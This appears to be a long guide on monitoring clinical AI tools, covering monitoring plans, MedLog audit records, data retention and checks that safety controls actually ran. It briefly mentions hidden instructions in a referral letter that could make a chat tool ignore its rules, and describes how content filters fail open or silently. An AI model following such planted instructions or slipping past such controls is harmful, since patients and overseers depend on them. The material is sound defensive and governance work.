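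Normal behaviour has to be defined separately for each use, because a rate of positive feedback that would be alarming for one automation can be the target for another. Shah and colleagues report that clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the patients whom one Stanford automation flagged as possible candidates for hospice care. For the automation that looks for surgical infections, the target is only 10%, because Stanford wants it to catch nearly every infection and accepts many false alarms.

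The definition also needs a range, because measurements fluctuate. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 across periods. A warning set at 0.69 would have gone off repeatedly even though the model's overall performance was stable.

When UCSF introduced an AI scribe, it could measure far more than it had time for. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how clinicians, data scientists and others rated each possible measure for importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. Measures went forward if they scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This is a sensible way to start, but it drops measures that are important but hard to collect, which might include whether doctors actually read the drafts they sign. A hospital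 that uses this method should keep a list of the measures it dropped, so that it has a record of which failures it chose not to monitor.

Some warnings need a response before the next scheduled review. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, includes a sample plan for an agent that triages patients. Software flags cases where the agent's confidence is below 0.8, any vital sign is missing or intake takes more than 300 seconds. A clinical governance board reviews the system every 14 days, but the plan for withdrawing the agent is triggered without waiting for the board if the agent issues a diagnosis, issues a prescription or triages someone without vital signs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance and software updates. Its list of signals includes some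 that hospitals already collect for other reasons, such as calls to the IT help desk.

The last step is to name an owner. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions and research groups described their monitoring as ad hoc. A senior informatics doctor recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first rule had been to check each model at least once a year. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations now share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a single named steward, along with a plan for pausing, recalibrating and retiring a model. A hospital can do both: it needs all three kinds of expertise, but one of the three people should have the duty and the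 authority to act on warnings, because otherwise each may assume that another is dealing with them.

### Stanford's framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-part framework in use at Stanford Health Care. System integrity covers whether the system runs, including downtime, errors and the side effects of changes to other software. Performance covers whether its outputs stay accurate as patients and medical practice change. Impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do.

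One of Stanford's traditional models, described in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025), estimates a patient's risk of undiagnosed peripheral artery disease from diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions. The disease narrows the arteries, most often in the legs, and can lead to amputation. Patients at high risk answer a questionnaire about symptoms. If they have symptoms, their primary care doctor gets a notification and can refer them to a vascular clinic, which compares blood pressure in the leg and the arm.

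A fault at any step can leave a patient undiagnosed. If the prescription data stop arriving, that is a system integrity problem. If most of the patients who reach the clinic are healthy, that is a performance problem. If doctors ignore the notifications, the model may still be running perfectly and predicting well, so only an impact measure will reveal the problem. Something like this seems to have happened at Stanford. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the Stanford paper by the vendor OwnYourAI, reports that an impact review found some process metrics below their thresholds. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients then got a diagnostic workup.

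The hospice automation, a generative example, uses a language model to screen 600 charts and find the 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care. Shah Lab estimates that this saves 18 to 20 hours of staff time a day. For system integrity, Stanford counts runs and errors and measures how long each job takes. The team also periodically extracts some test patients' records again and compares them with the original copies, since a difference may mean that the software no longer retrieves the right data. For performance, the team tracks feedback, which is 81% positive. For impact, it tracks the share of clinician-confirmed patients who are referred to inpatient hospice care, which is 20%.

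Censinet reports that, under the plan, Stanford also adjusts or retires the tool if too many clinicians answer its suggestions with "Not relevant".

The 81% doesn't account for eligible patients whom the automation misses, however, because clinicians give feedback only on the patients it flags. If it misses someone among the other 560 or more, nobody gets a question about that patient. Stanford's test set can reveal missed patients, but only among those in the set. Some of the other automations have no performance figure, because Stanford launched them before it was consistently collecting feedback.

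In a talk to data scientists, Keyes, the framework's lead author, said his team had feared that language models would make the framework useless, but found that the same three parts were enough. Performance was the hardest part to adapt. Tests cannot cover every use of a chat tool, so the team also looks for known kinds of failure across several uses at once. One monthly report estimated how often three models made claims that the patient's chart did not support. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, made such claims much more often than the other two, and the team recommended dropping it.

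### Four monitoring strategies

| Strategy | Best case | Main cost | Suitable risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-measurement | A fixed task with known right answers | Faults can go unseen between measurements | Low; a useful addition at higher levels |
| Review of a sample | Errors that only a clinician would recognise | Clinicians' time | Medium and high |
| A record of every interaction | Reconstructing a case or confirming that a control ran | Storage, privacy protection and access to vendors' data | High |
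| Monitoring by shared capability | Several tools that use the same language model | A fault in one tool can disappear in the total | Any level, but never alone for high-risk uses |

Suppose the invented hospital measures its scribe's error rate every three months, and an update doubles the rate of serious errors to 1% the day after a measurement. By the next measurement, the scribe will have drafted 60,000 notes and made 300 extra serious errors. A three-month delay is tolerable for a tool that predicts missed appointments.

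A monthly review of 200 notes would give the hospital a chance to notice sooner. But if each note takes ten minutes, the review takes 33 hours of clinicians' time and finds, on average, only one of the month's 100 serious errors. The review can help estimate the error rate and reveal new kinds of error, but it does little to protect patients whose notes are not sampled.

A record of every interaction covers all 20,000 notes, including the one that a patient's daughter asks about, but a person or software must still examine the notes to find the wrong ones. The record is especially useful for failures that can be detected without clinical judgement. For example, software can search it in seconds and find every draft without a dose-check result on the day the failure occurs.

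Kellogg and colleagues proposed the fourth strategy specifically for general-purpose language models. Many clinical tasks draw on the same few abilities, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts, so they proposed monitoring each ability across all the tasks that use it. A traditional model learns one task from a particular group of patients, so its developers can expect it to get worse as patients change. Language models do not learn clinical tasks this way, and their failures are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the setting in which people use them.

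The paper's main example is an imagined hospital where three tools use the same model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each tool's output. No single tool has enough reports to cause concern, but the combined reports show that the model leaves things out when its input is too long. Shortening the input fixes all three tools.

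Pooling reports across tools can reveal a problem that separate counts miss. Suppose three tools each normally get two such reports a month, and one month each gets four. If reports arrive independently, a single tool will get four or more about 14% of the time by chance, so its count alone would not cause concern. The three together will get twelve or more only about 2% of the time. But pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose instead that one tool gets six reports and the others get their usual two. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, which is a clear warning, but a total of ten or more would occur about 8% of the time. A hospital should therefore check both the total and the separate counts.

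Kellogg and colleagues did not test the strategy in a hospital, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet settled the list of abilities or the thresholds for action. They suggest that other AI models screen outputs cheaply and people review the flagged ones, but the screening models would need checking too. They also accept that some very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no human involved, need individual monitoring. Stanford's comparison of three models measured one kind of failure across several uses and led to a decision, which suggests that part of the strategy is already practical.

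### A plan for the scribe

The invented hospital's scribe is a high-risk use, so the hospital records every interaction, reviews a monthly sample and tests the scribe after each update. Under the strictest rule, a draft with no dose-check result waits until the check has run or a pharmacist has reviewed the draft. This causes little delay. If the hospital drafts its 20,000 notes over 22 eight-hour working days, a twenty-minute outage like Tuesday's would hold up about 38 of them. The hospital sets the warning for serious errors at twice the normal rate, because the rate in a small sample will often be somewhat above 0.5% by chance.

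| Use and risk | Controls | Normal behaviour | Monitoring | Owner | Warnings and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe drafting visit notes; high | Dose check; doctor's sign-off | 20,000 notes a month; serious errors in 0.5% of drafts; a dose-check result for every draft; a doctor's signature on every final note | Record of every interaction; daily count of notes, dose-check results and signatures; monthly review of a random sample; repeat of the test recordings after every known update | Chief medical information officer, who can switch the scribe off; a named deputy when they are away | No dose-check result: hold the draft. Final note without a signature: return it to the doctor the same day. Daily notes 20% below the usual number: IT investigates that day. Estimated serious errors above 1%: review more notes within a week, and pause the scribe if they confirm the rise. Worse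 test results after an update: pause the scribe and call the vendor. |

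## Recording each interaction

The invented hospital plans to record every interaction with its scribe, so it has to decide what each record should contain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined health system that uses an AI tool to draft visit notes and follow-up plans. Several months after launch, the patient safety office notices a group of cases of late follow-up on abnormal test results, and in many of them the doctor had used the tool. To learn whether the tool contributed to the delays, reviewers need to know which version was running at each visit, which prompt and settings it used, when those changed, and how often doctors accepted its plans with few edits. In many current deployments, they would have to piece this together from the vendor's documentation, the settings of the patient-record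 system, developers' tracking tools and old emails.

### The nine fields of MedLog

MedLog, the standard format that Noori and colleagues tried at four sites, brings most of this information together. They compare it to syslog, the protocol that computers and network devices use to report events to a central log. A MedLog record covers one call to a model, so an interaction that involves several calls produces several records. Each record has nine fields:

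| Field | Contents | Question after an incident | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The record's ID, the server and the times | When did this happen? | Nobody can match the note to an outage |
| Model | The model and its version | Which version wrote the draft? | Nobody can find other notes from a faulty version |
| User | The person or program that called the model | Who was using the tool? | Staff do not know whom to ask |
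| Target | The patient, or another subject such as an insurance claim | Which patient does this concern? | The hospital cannot tell which patients to contact |
| Inputs | The prompt and the data | What information did the model have? | Bad data and a bad model look the same |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as retrieved passages and confidence scores | How did the model get from input to output? | Reviewers cannot find the step that went wrong |
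| Outputs | What the model gave the user | What did the doctor see? | The AI's errors look the same as the doctor's |
| Outcomes | Later clinical actions and results | What happened to the patient? | Harm looks the same as a near miss |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Did anyone notice a problem? | Early warnings disappear |

The header should include the time the system retrieved the model's inputs and the time the model ran. A long gap between them means the model used old data.

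The model field records the version, but not who approved it or why. Ojewale and colleagues therefore recommend logging approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events. If the scribe's vendor replaces prompt template 11 with template 12, the interaction records show which notes came from template 12, and a separate change log shows who accepted the change.

The user field should at least identify the program that made the call and, where possible, trace the call to a person. Tracing it to a person is easier in a clinic than on a ward, where several people share a patient's care and the doctor named in the record may not be the one who acted on the output.

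Artifacts are optional in MedLog, but they matter a lot for a chat tool. If the tool fails to mention a penicillin allergy, the list of passages it retrieved shows whether the search missed the allergy or the model left it out. If a tool remembers earlier sessions, the record also needs a snapshot of that memory, because the prompt alone might not explain an answer. Duke's Scout kept nothing between tasks during the period that *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* covers, so earlier tasks could not have affected its answers.

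The outcome field is the hardest to fill, because an outcome may come months later, in another health system, and have several causes. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the evidence is for each link between an interaction and an outcome. For example, a doctor's statement that an alert prompted a treatment is better evidence than the fact that the treatment followed an hour later.

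Feedback is often sparse. In the MedLog pilot in Vietnam, which monitored tetanus patients, clinicians commented on 1,105 of 3,406 alerts, about a third. The alerts went to a study clinician who was not caring for the patients, so a hospital should expect less feedback from busy staff.

### A record for one visit note

A MedLog system builds each record from separate messages. It sends the first when the model call begins, with the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as they become available. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* allows software to write each message only once, so a correction must be sent as a new message. The specification is still at version 0.0.1 and does not fully match Noori and colleagues' paper. For example, it requires a target in every opening message, while the paper treats the target as optional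 for some models.

Because the first message precedes the output, a record exists even if the model call fails. Suppose the example hospital's sepsis score crashes for 30 inpatients overnight. If the system logs only finished scores, those patients look the same as patients who were not due for a score, but if it also logs the start of each call, staff can find all 30 by searching for starts without outputs. Logging starts does not reveal calls that never begin. The two Mayo Clinic algorithms that stopped receiving scans would have produced no messages, so a hospital also has to compare the number of starts with an independent count, such as the number of visits that day.

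None of the nine fields is specifically for safety controls, so a governance team has to add entries for them. Two papers offer a reasonable starting point, though neither reports results from live care. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe software that checks the actions an AI agent proposes, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility. For each action, it records a verdict, a reason code, and the versions of the policy and the checking software. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, argue that every safety control needs a defined trigger, response, owner and log entry.

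The table below shows what the record might look like for last Tuesday's note, which listed a drug the patient had never taken. The visit took place before the hospital began holding drafts that had no dose-check result.

| Time | Message | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:41:02 | Start | Header: event E2, run R1, parent event E1 (the transcription). Model: scribe 4.2, prompt template 12. User: Dr Lind, through the scribe app. Target: patient 3381. Inputs: link to the transcript, and its hash |
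| 10:41:19 | Artifact | The transcript line behind each drug in the draft |
| 10:41:20 | Output | Link to the draft, which lists amlodipine among the patient's drugs |
| 10:41:50 | Control status (added) | Dose check 3.1: on; started at 10:41:20; no result. Reason: drug database unavailable. Response: draft went to the doctor without a warning. Owner: chief pharmacist |
| 10:43:52 | Control status (added) | Sign-off: Dr Lind opened the draft at 10:43:10 and signed it at 10:43:52, with no edits |
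| Following Monday | Outcome | Daughter reported the error; Dr Lind corrected the chart; patient had taken no doses |
| Following Monday | Feedback | Dr Lind: "This is her husband's drug." |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. Each later message also has its own ID and a link back to E2.

With this record, the hospital can explain to the daughter what went wrong. The transcript line shows that she mentioned her father's amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and the scribe listed it as her mother's. The dose check would have flagged the drug, but it never finished, and the doctor signed the draft after 42 seconds. Staff can also search for the same reason code to find the other drafts from the outage, about 38 in all.

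Recording interactions need not slow care down. In a bench test of ClinGuard on one workstation, the checking and recording stages took about a tenth of a second per action, less than 1% of the total time. Noori and colleagues recommend writing the log in the background so that slow logging cannot delay an alarm.

### Reconstructing an agent's actions

An agent may make many calls to complete one task. In MedLog, records from the same run share a run ID, and each can include the ID of its parent event, the step that led to it.

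Suppose the hypothetical hospital's agent orders a repeat potassium test for a patient who does not need one. A search for the run ID returns four records, which show that the agent read the visit note, looked up the latest potassium result, ordered the test and booked an appointment. A reviewer follows the order's parent ID back to the lookup and finds that it returned a high value from two years ago instead of last week's normal one. Without these IDs, staff would have to guess from timestamps which of the day's thousands of records belonged together.

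The best evidence that recording each interaction works comes from the sepsis reporting system in San Diego, which produced a median of 63 records per patient. But that system follows a fixed procedure, while an agent may choose its own steps, call other models and update its memory. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated MedLog on agents.

### Where to capture the record

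The vendor's product usually provides the most data. According to Physicians Practice (2026), a trade outlet, every visit with an AI scribe produces an audio stream, a transcript, a draft and data about the visit, all held by the vendor. The vendor can also record the exact prompt and model version. However, it may not learn what happens after the draft enters the patient record, including the doctor's edits, later orders and any harm. The hospital also depends on the vendor to keep the log and hand it over unaltered, although signed receipts can make later changes detectable.

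A second option is a gateway, a program that sits between the hospital's applications and the model and passes each call along. Noori and colleagues recommend gateways because a hospital can add one without changing the model. This suits a chat tool that the hospital runs itself. But a scribe that runs in the vendor's cloud may call its model from there, bypassing the hospital's gateway. A question that a doctor types into a consumer chatbot on a personal phone also bypasses it. A gateway also does not record what the application does with the model's answer before the doctor sees it.

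Even when a call passes through the gateway, the log may not include the text of the prompt and answer. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software. An earlier version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any tool that captures prompts and answers to offer a way to turn capture off, partly because users may enter personal information. A hospital should check this setting before it needs the log.

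The patient-record system holds the final note, the signature, and the patient's later orders and results. It generally lacks the transcript, the prompt and any drafts the doctor discarded. Its audit log records who opened or changed which part of a record, and when, but Noori and colleagues point out that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. For the amlodipine note, the log would show that Dr Lind signed at 10:43:52, but not that a scribe had written the draft or that the dose check had failed. The log is still useful for the outcomes field because it can show, for instance, whether a doctor opened the laboratory results after reading an AI answer.

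The hypothetical hospital therefore needs all three kinds of information about its scribe: the vendor's messages, the status of the hospital's own dose check, and signatures and outcomes from the patient-record system. A shared visit number lets software link these records. If the vendor uses its own numbers, staff have to match records by doctor and time, which is likely to fail when visits run late or overlap.

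### Labels inside the patient record

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking AI-produced data in patient records. HL7 is a standards organisation, and FHIR is its format for exchanging health data such as a test result or a care plan. The guide requires any such item that AI produced or altered to carry a label with the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". An extra label can mark a single element, such as one diagnosis in a report. A hospital can also attach a provenance entry that identifies the AI system, the prompt, the data the system used and the person who verified the output.

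The label alone is of little use in an investigation. It does not show how much of an item came from AI or whether a clinician reviewed it, and the provenance entry is optional. In the invented hospital, all 20,000 of the scribe's monthly notes would carry the same label.

Labels could be more useful to other software. If amlodipine had stayed in the chart, a label on that element would have let checking software identify the drug as coming from an AI tool and avoid treating it as independent confirmation of a later AI answer.

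The scheme also relies on software to label its own use of AI. HL7 excludes detecting AI use from the guide's scope, so if a doctor pastes text from a general chat tool into a note, the patient-record system may not label it. The guide does not yet cover HL7's older formats, which some systems still use. The current text is a working build for trial use, not an authorised publication. Since the January 2026 ballot version, HL7 has made the label mandatory and added a way to record the AI's level of certainty.

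### How much to record

The four MedLog pilots produced very different numbers of records:

| Site and use | Patients | Days | Records | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City, tetanus alerts | 15 | 289 | 3,406 | 227 |
| San Diego, sepsis reporting | 60 | 89 | 3,766 | 63 |
| Bern, intensive care risk scores | 212 | 114 | 223,840 | 1,056 |
| New York, missed appointments | 791,319 | 244 | 2,914,264 | 4 |

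The number of patients is a poor guide to volume, because some models run far more often than others.

Noori and colleagues expect a whole hospital's AI logs to take up gigabytes to terabytes a day, and the hospital also has to pay for indexing, encryption and backup. For a scribe, though, storage is a weak reason not to record everything. If the transcript, prompt, draft and other entries for one note take up 50 kilobytes, a month's 20,000 notes need only 1 gigabyte. Keeping fifteen minutes of compressed speech per note, at about 3.6 megabytes each, would add 72 gigabytes a month. Storage is more likely to be a problem for medical images and for agents that make many calls per task.

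Where recording every interaction in full costs too much, a hospital can keep a compact record of each one and save the details for only some, such as a random sample. With a 10% random sample, the invented hospital would have details for about 10 of the month's 100 serious errors, and a 90% chance of having none for the amlodipine note.

Risk-triggered capture saves the details when something looks wrong, such as a low confidence score or a missing dose-check result. It would have caught the amlodipine note, but it misses errors that look normal. The pilot in Vietnam had this problem. Its system created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus passed 50%, so the log can't be used to work out how often the model gave a low score to a patient who was getting worse. The log in Bern also covered predictions that raised no alarm, so it could be used to find misleadingly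 low scores.

Noori and colleagues suggest recording interactions in full detail during pilots and after major updates. Once a system is stable, they suggest keeping that detail only for a sample of interactions or for those that meet a risk trigger. They warn that triggers tend to select cases that someone already recognises as unusual, while slow failures may develop among the remaining cases. Recording a random sample as well as the triggered cases would reduce this bias.

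### How long to keep it

Many scribe recordings are kept only briefly. According to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. Vendors may let the customer choose how long to keep data. Heidi offers periods from 1 to 90 days for transcripts, according to its *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, the software keeps everything until an administrator sets a limit, then permanently deletes anything older each night.

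If the daughter had waited three weeks to ask about the note, a hospital with UCLA's policy could no longer have told her whether the scribe had misunderstood the conversation or invented the drug. The late follow-ups that Ojewale and colleagues imagine were discovered only after several months, when even a transcript kept for 90 days might be gone. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* includes sample wording telling patients that the recording will be deleted even sooner, once the clinician has checked the notes. If the clinician misses an error during that check, the recording that could reveal it is still deleted.

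IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold* (2025), a patient group's account of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions delete transcripts after the doctor finalises the note, mainly for fear that they could become evidence in malpractice cases. The account is second-hand, but the fear is reasonable because a transcript can contradict the signed note. A transcript can also clear a doctor, so a hospital that deletes every transcript loses that protection.

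In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, the lawyer Alaap Shah proposes a compromise in which clinician-reviewed content goes in the medical record, drafts follow a retention policy, and system logs go in a separate governance file. This keeps the medical record readable, but a court may still be able to order disclosure of the separate file. A US hospital that expects a lawsuit also generally has to stop deleting relevant evidence, even if its retention policy calls for deletion.

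Patients have their own reasons to want recordings deleted, because they tell doctors things they tell nobody else. 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that Mayo records conversations between patients and nurses unless the patient opts out, and that some patients probably do not know they are being recorded. Patients who do not know about a recording cannot object to how long the hospital keeps it. But deletion can also hurt patients, because they can read their notes but typically not the transcript, and so depend on the hospital to check a disputed note against it.

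Noori and colleagues recommend treating MedLog data as strictly as patient records, with encryption, role-based access, and a log of everyone who views the data. Records can replace patients' names with pseudonyms and raw text with links. The system in Bern, for example, stored links to cells in the hospital's database. Links reduce the number of sensitive copies, but they fail if someone deletes the original. If someone corrects a laboratory value, the link may lead to a number the model never received. A hash can reveal the change but not restore the old value. These measures also leave the vendor's own copy in place.

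Tiered retention is better because the least sensitive parts of a record are often useful for the longest. The invented hospital might keep IDs, times, versions, control status and hashes for as long as it keeps the note itself. It might keep drafts and transcripts for 180 days and audio for 30 days, but it would keep everything connected with a complaint until the case closed. If its vendor kept transcripts for only 90 days, the hospital would have to copy them into its own storage. If an error came to light after a year, the hospital could still tell which version produced the note and whether the dose check ran, but not what anyone said in the room.

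The same records also let managers monitor staff. A manager could use the entry for Dr Lind's 42-second review to investigate the amlodipine error, or to rank every doctor in the hospital by how long they spend on each draft. Noori and colleagues suggest presenting MedLog as a tool for learning and giving clinicians a strong voice in its governance. That may build trust, but it does not stop a later manager from using the data differently. A written rule could offer more protection, for example by limiting routine reports to whole departments and allowing access to a named doctor's records only for an incident review. But in a department with two doctors, an average would hide very little. Removing names would protect staff better, but then nobody could trace the review to Dr Lind and ask what happened. Monitoring can also make the recorded review times less accurate, since a doctor who expects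 to be ranked can leave each draft open for another minute before signing.

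## Confirming that safety controls ran in each interaction

The record of the amlodipine note shows that the dose check started but returned no result. Without that entry, staff would have had only the settings page, which would have shown the check as active all day.

Five steps must happen for a safety control to protect a patient. Someone must configure the control with the right rules and limits, and switch it on for the site and software in use. In each interaction, the AI tool must then call the control, the control must finish with a result, and software or a person must act on that result. The result can be a pass, a flag (a warning that lets the output continue), a block, an error or a time-out. An error or a time-out means that the control has not judged the output, so it should not count as a pass.

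| Step | How the dose check could fail | What staff would see |
|---|---|---|
| Configured | The rule uses an old code for a drug | A pass for every draft that mentions the drug |
| Switched on | Nobody activated the check for a new clinic | "Active" on the hospital's settings page |
| Called | A new version of the scribe skips the check | No errors in the check's log, because it received no drafts |
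| Finished | The drug database is down | A draft that looks like any other |
| Acted on | The flag appears in a panel that doctors keep closed | A flag in the log, as if the check had done its job |

### How commercial filters fail unnoticed

Companies that sell access to language models also supply filters for harmful content, and their manuals describe several of these failures. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, a request still completes with the usual success code if the filter is down or too slow. The only sign of the failure is an error in a separate field, with the message "The contents are not filtered", so an application that reads only the reply's text will miss it.

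Model Armor, Google Cloud's filter for prompts and responses, uses one field to show whether any filter found a match and another to show whether all, some or none of the filters ran. According to Google Cloud's reference pages, a server error or a permission problem can prevent a filter from running. A hospital that stores only the first field could mistake unexamined text for text that was checked and found clean.

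Failures at the earlier steps are just as easy to miss. On Microsoft's platform, creating a filter and attaching it to a model are separate steps, so a filter can exist without being attached to any model. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported attaching a filter to a model and saving it, then being unable to trigger any of its categories. The post shows why a saved setting is weak evidence that a filter is running, although one user's report does not establish a fault in the product.

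Some controls also run only under certain conditions. Microsoft lets customers apply one set of controls to both models and agents, but controls that concern only an agent's actions do not run on models. Microsoft's groundedness check, which compares an answer with its source documents, works only in four regions and only when the reply is delivered piece by piece. If a developer changed an application to deliver whole replies, the check could stop running even if the filter's settings stayed the same.

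The last step can fail for ordinary reasons. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of cases at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a printer that failed to print more than 1,000 letters notifying patients of test results. In another case, a clinician had chosen to be notified only of abnormal results, but the system had no cut-off for "abnormal" for one laboratory test. The test's abnormal result therefore produced no notification, and the clinician missed it.

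### The main automated controls

Input filters check what goes into a model for problems such as hidden instructions in a referral letter that could make a chat tool ignore its rules. Privacy filters look for personal details that should not leave the hospital or appear in an answer. Both should record a result even when they find nothing, because otherwise an empty log could mean either that the filter found no problems or that it did not run.

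A check of a draft against the patient record looks for statements that the record does not support. It needs a current copy of the right patient's record, so its result should include the patient's ID and the time the copy was made. Dose and allergy rules are simpler. They compare each drug with the patient's allergies, the patient's other drugs and a list of limits, and their results should include the version of that list.

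Scope limits restrict what a tool may do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, gives the example of an agent that drafts requests for insurers to approve a treatment. The agent needs permission to read a patient's problem list, but not to change the medication list. The hospital can enforce this limit in the software that grants access to records, which is safer than relying on an instruction in the agent's prompt. To confirm that the limit works, staff can have the agent attempt a forbidden change on a test patient and check that the record system blocks it.

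Crisis escalation passes a conversation to a human when a patient appears to be in danger. DiMe's profile of Shannon describes a possible rule that a mental health chatbot must escalate every crisis trigger to a clinician. The evidence for this control has to include the clinician's acknowledgement, because the message may have gone to an unattended inbox.

Controls can also interfere with each other. Elhanafy (2025), a developer writing on a Microsoft forum, wanted an agent to respond to signs of self-harm with a set action. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking setting, the agent sometimes failed to follow the instruction or stopped before finishing. The post does not prove that the filter was the cause, but a filter that blocks a message about suicide may also remove the signal that should bring in a human.

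A clinician's sign-off is a control too, but a signature shows only that someone signed, and cannot show how carefully they read.

### Letting the output through or holding it back

When a safety control fails, the system can either let the output through unchecked (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed). The same filter can do either, depending on how a developer connects it. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that Vertex, Google's platform for running models, can skip the Model Armor filter and continue when the filter is unavailable, so a normal reply does not prove that screening took place. LangChain's *ModelArmorSanitizeResponseRunnable*, a component that connects applications to the same filter, fails open only if a developer turns on one setting, which is off by default. A hospital should ask its vendor whether the control fails open or closed, then test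 this by making the control fail on purpose.

When a safety control fails to run, whether to release or withhold the output depends on which would do more harm. A visit note can usually wait twenty minutes for a dose check. A sepsis alert is too urgent to hold, so it should go through even if the software that removes duplicate alerts fails. In a conversation with a suicidal patient, an unfiltered reply and silence are both dangerous, so the tool could instead show a fixed message with a crisis number and page a clinician.

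Blocking output can cause problems even when the filter works. Müller (2025), another forum user, complained that Microsoft's filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatric sessions that licensed clinicians needed to document. Patients in those sessions may need to talk about self-harm, so a filter designed for the general public can block the most important part of the record.

The invented hospital holds any draft that has no dose-check result. This rule works for a short outage, but the scribe drafts about 114 notes an hour, so a database failure lasting a full working day would leave about 900 drafts waiting. The hospital also needs a plan for long outages. After an hour, for instance, doctors might write their own notes while pharmacists review the waiting drafts, starting with those that mention a new drug or dose.

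*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends specifying in advance when an agent pauses automatically, who can pause and restart it, how staff work while it is paused, and how often they test the pause switch. It suggests an exercise in which staff activate the switch and carry out the fallback plan, partly because the plan may depend on a role that nobody fills at night or at weekends.

### Alerts that stopped firing

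The best evidence on silent failure comes from rule-based alerts, which hospitals used long before language models. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. An alert was meant to suggest a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

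In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Existing patients kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients did not qualify for it until they had taken the drug for a year, so the failure had no visible effect at first. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the investigators happened to demonstrate the alert on test patients, and it did not fire. The team estimated that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 alerts (29%) had failed to fire.

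The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that another, which suggested lead tests for two-year-olds, had failed for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values should match, so the conditions were never true. The team estimated that 176,708 alerts were missing, about 208 a day. The staff's change log had no entry for the rule since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the edits from there, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

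These totals count alerts, and one patient can trigger the same alert several times, so fewer patients were affected. The study did not measure how many of those patients were harmed.

Users noticed the other two failures quickly because they produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, for example, the system recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Users have little reason to notice an alert that never appears. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, while reviews of alert performance had revealed them at only 6. The sample was small and self-selected, so these figures cannot be used to estimate a national rate.

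Later studies suggest that the problem also occurred outside Boston. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* analysed 68 cases from 14 US sites. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) found eight malfunctions in one alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. These malfunctions are relevant to AI scribes because the dose and allergy checks around them can use the same kind of rules and codes.

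### Counting results against interactions

Control coverage is the share of interactions requiring a control for which there is evidence that the control ran. The invented hospital calculates it by dividing the number of dose-check results in the dose check's own database by the number of scribe notes in the patient-record system. It counts passes, flags and blocks as results, but not errors or time-outs.

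Suppose that in the month after the outage there are 20,000 notes and 19,200 results. Coverage is 96%, which sounds good. A breakdown by site and software version gives a different picture:

| Site | Scribe version | Notes | Dose-check results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital | 4.2 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 100% |
| Northside clinic | 4.2 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 100% |
| Riverside clinic | 4.3 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
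| Total | | 20,000 | 19,200 | 96% |

All 800 missing results are from Riverside, where the dose check protected no patients. If Riverside's error rate is typical, about four of its notes that month contained serious errors. A warning set at 95% of the hospital's total would never have gone off.

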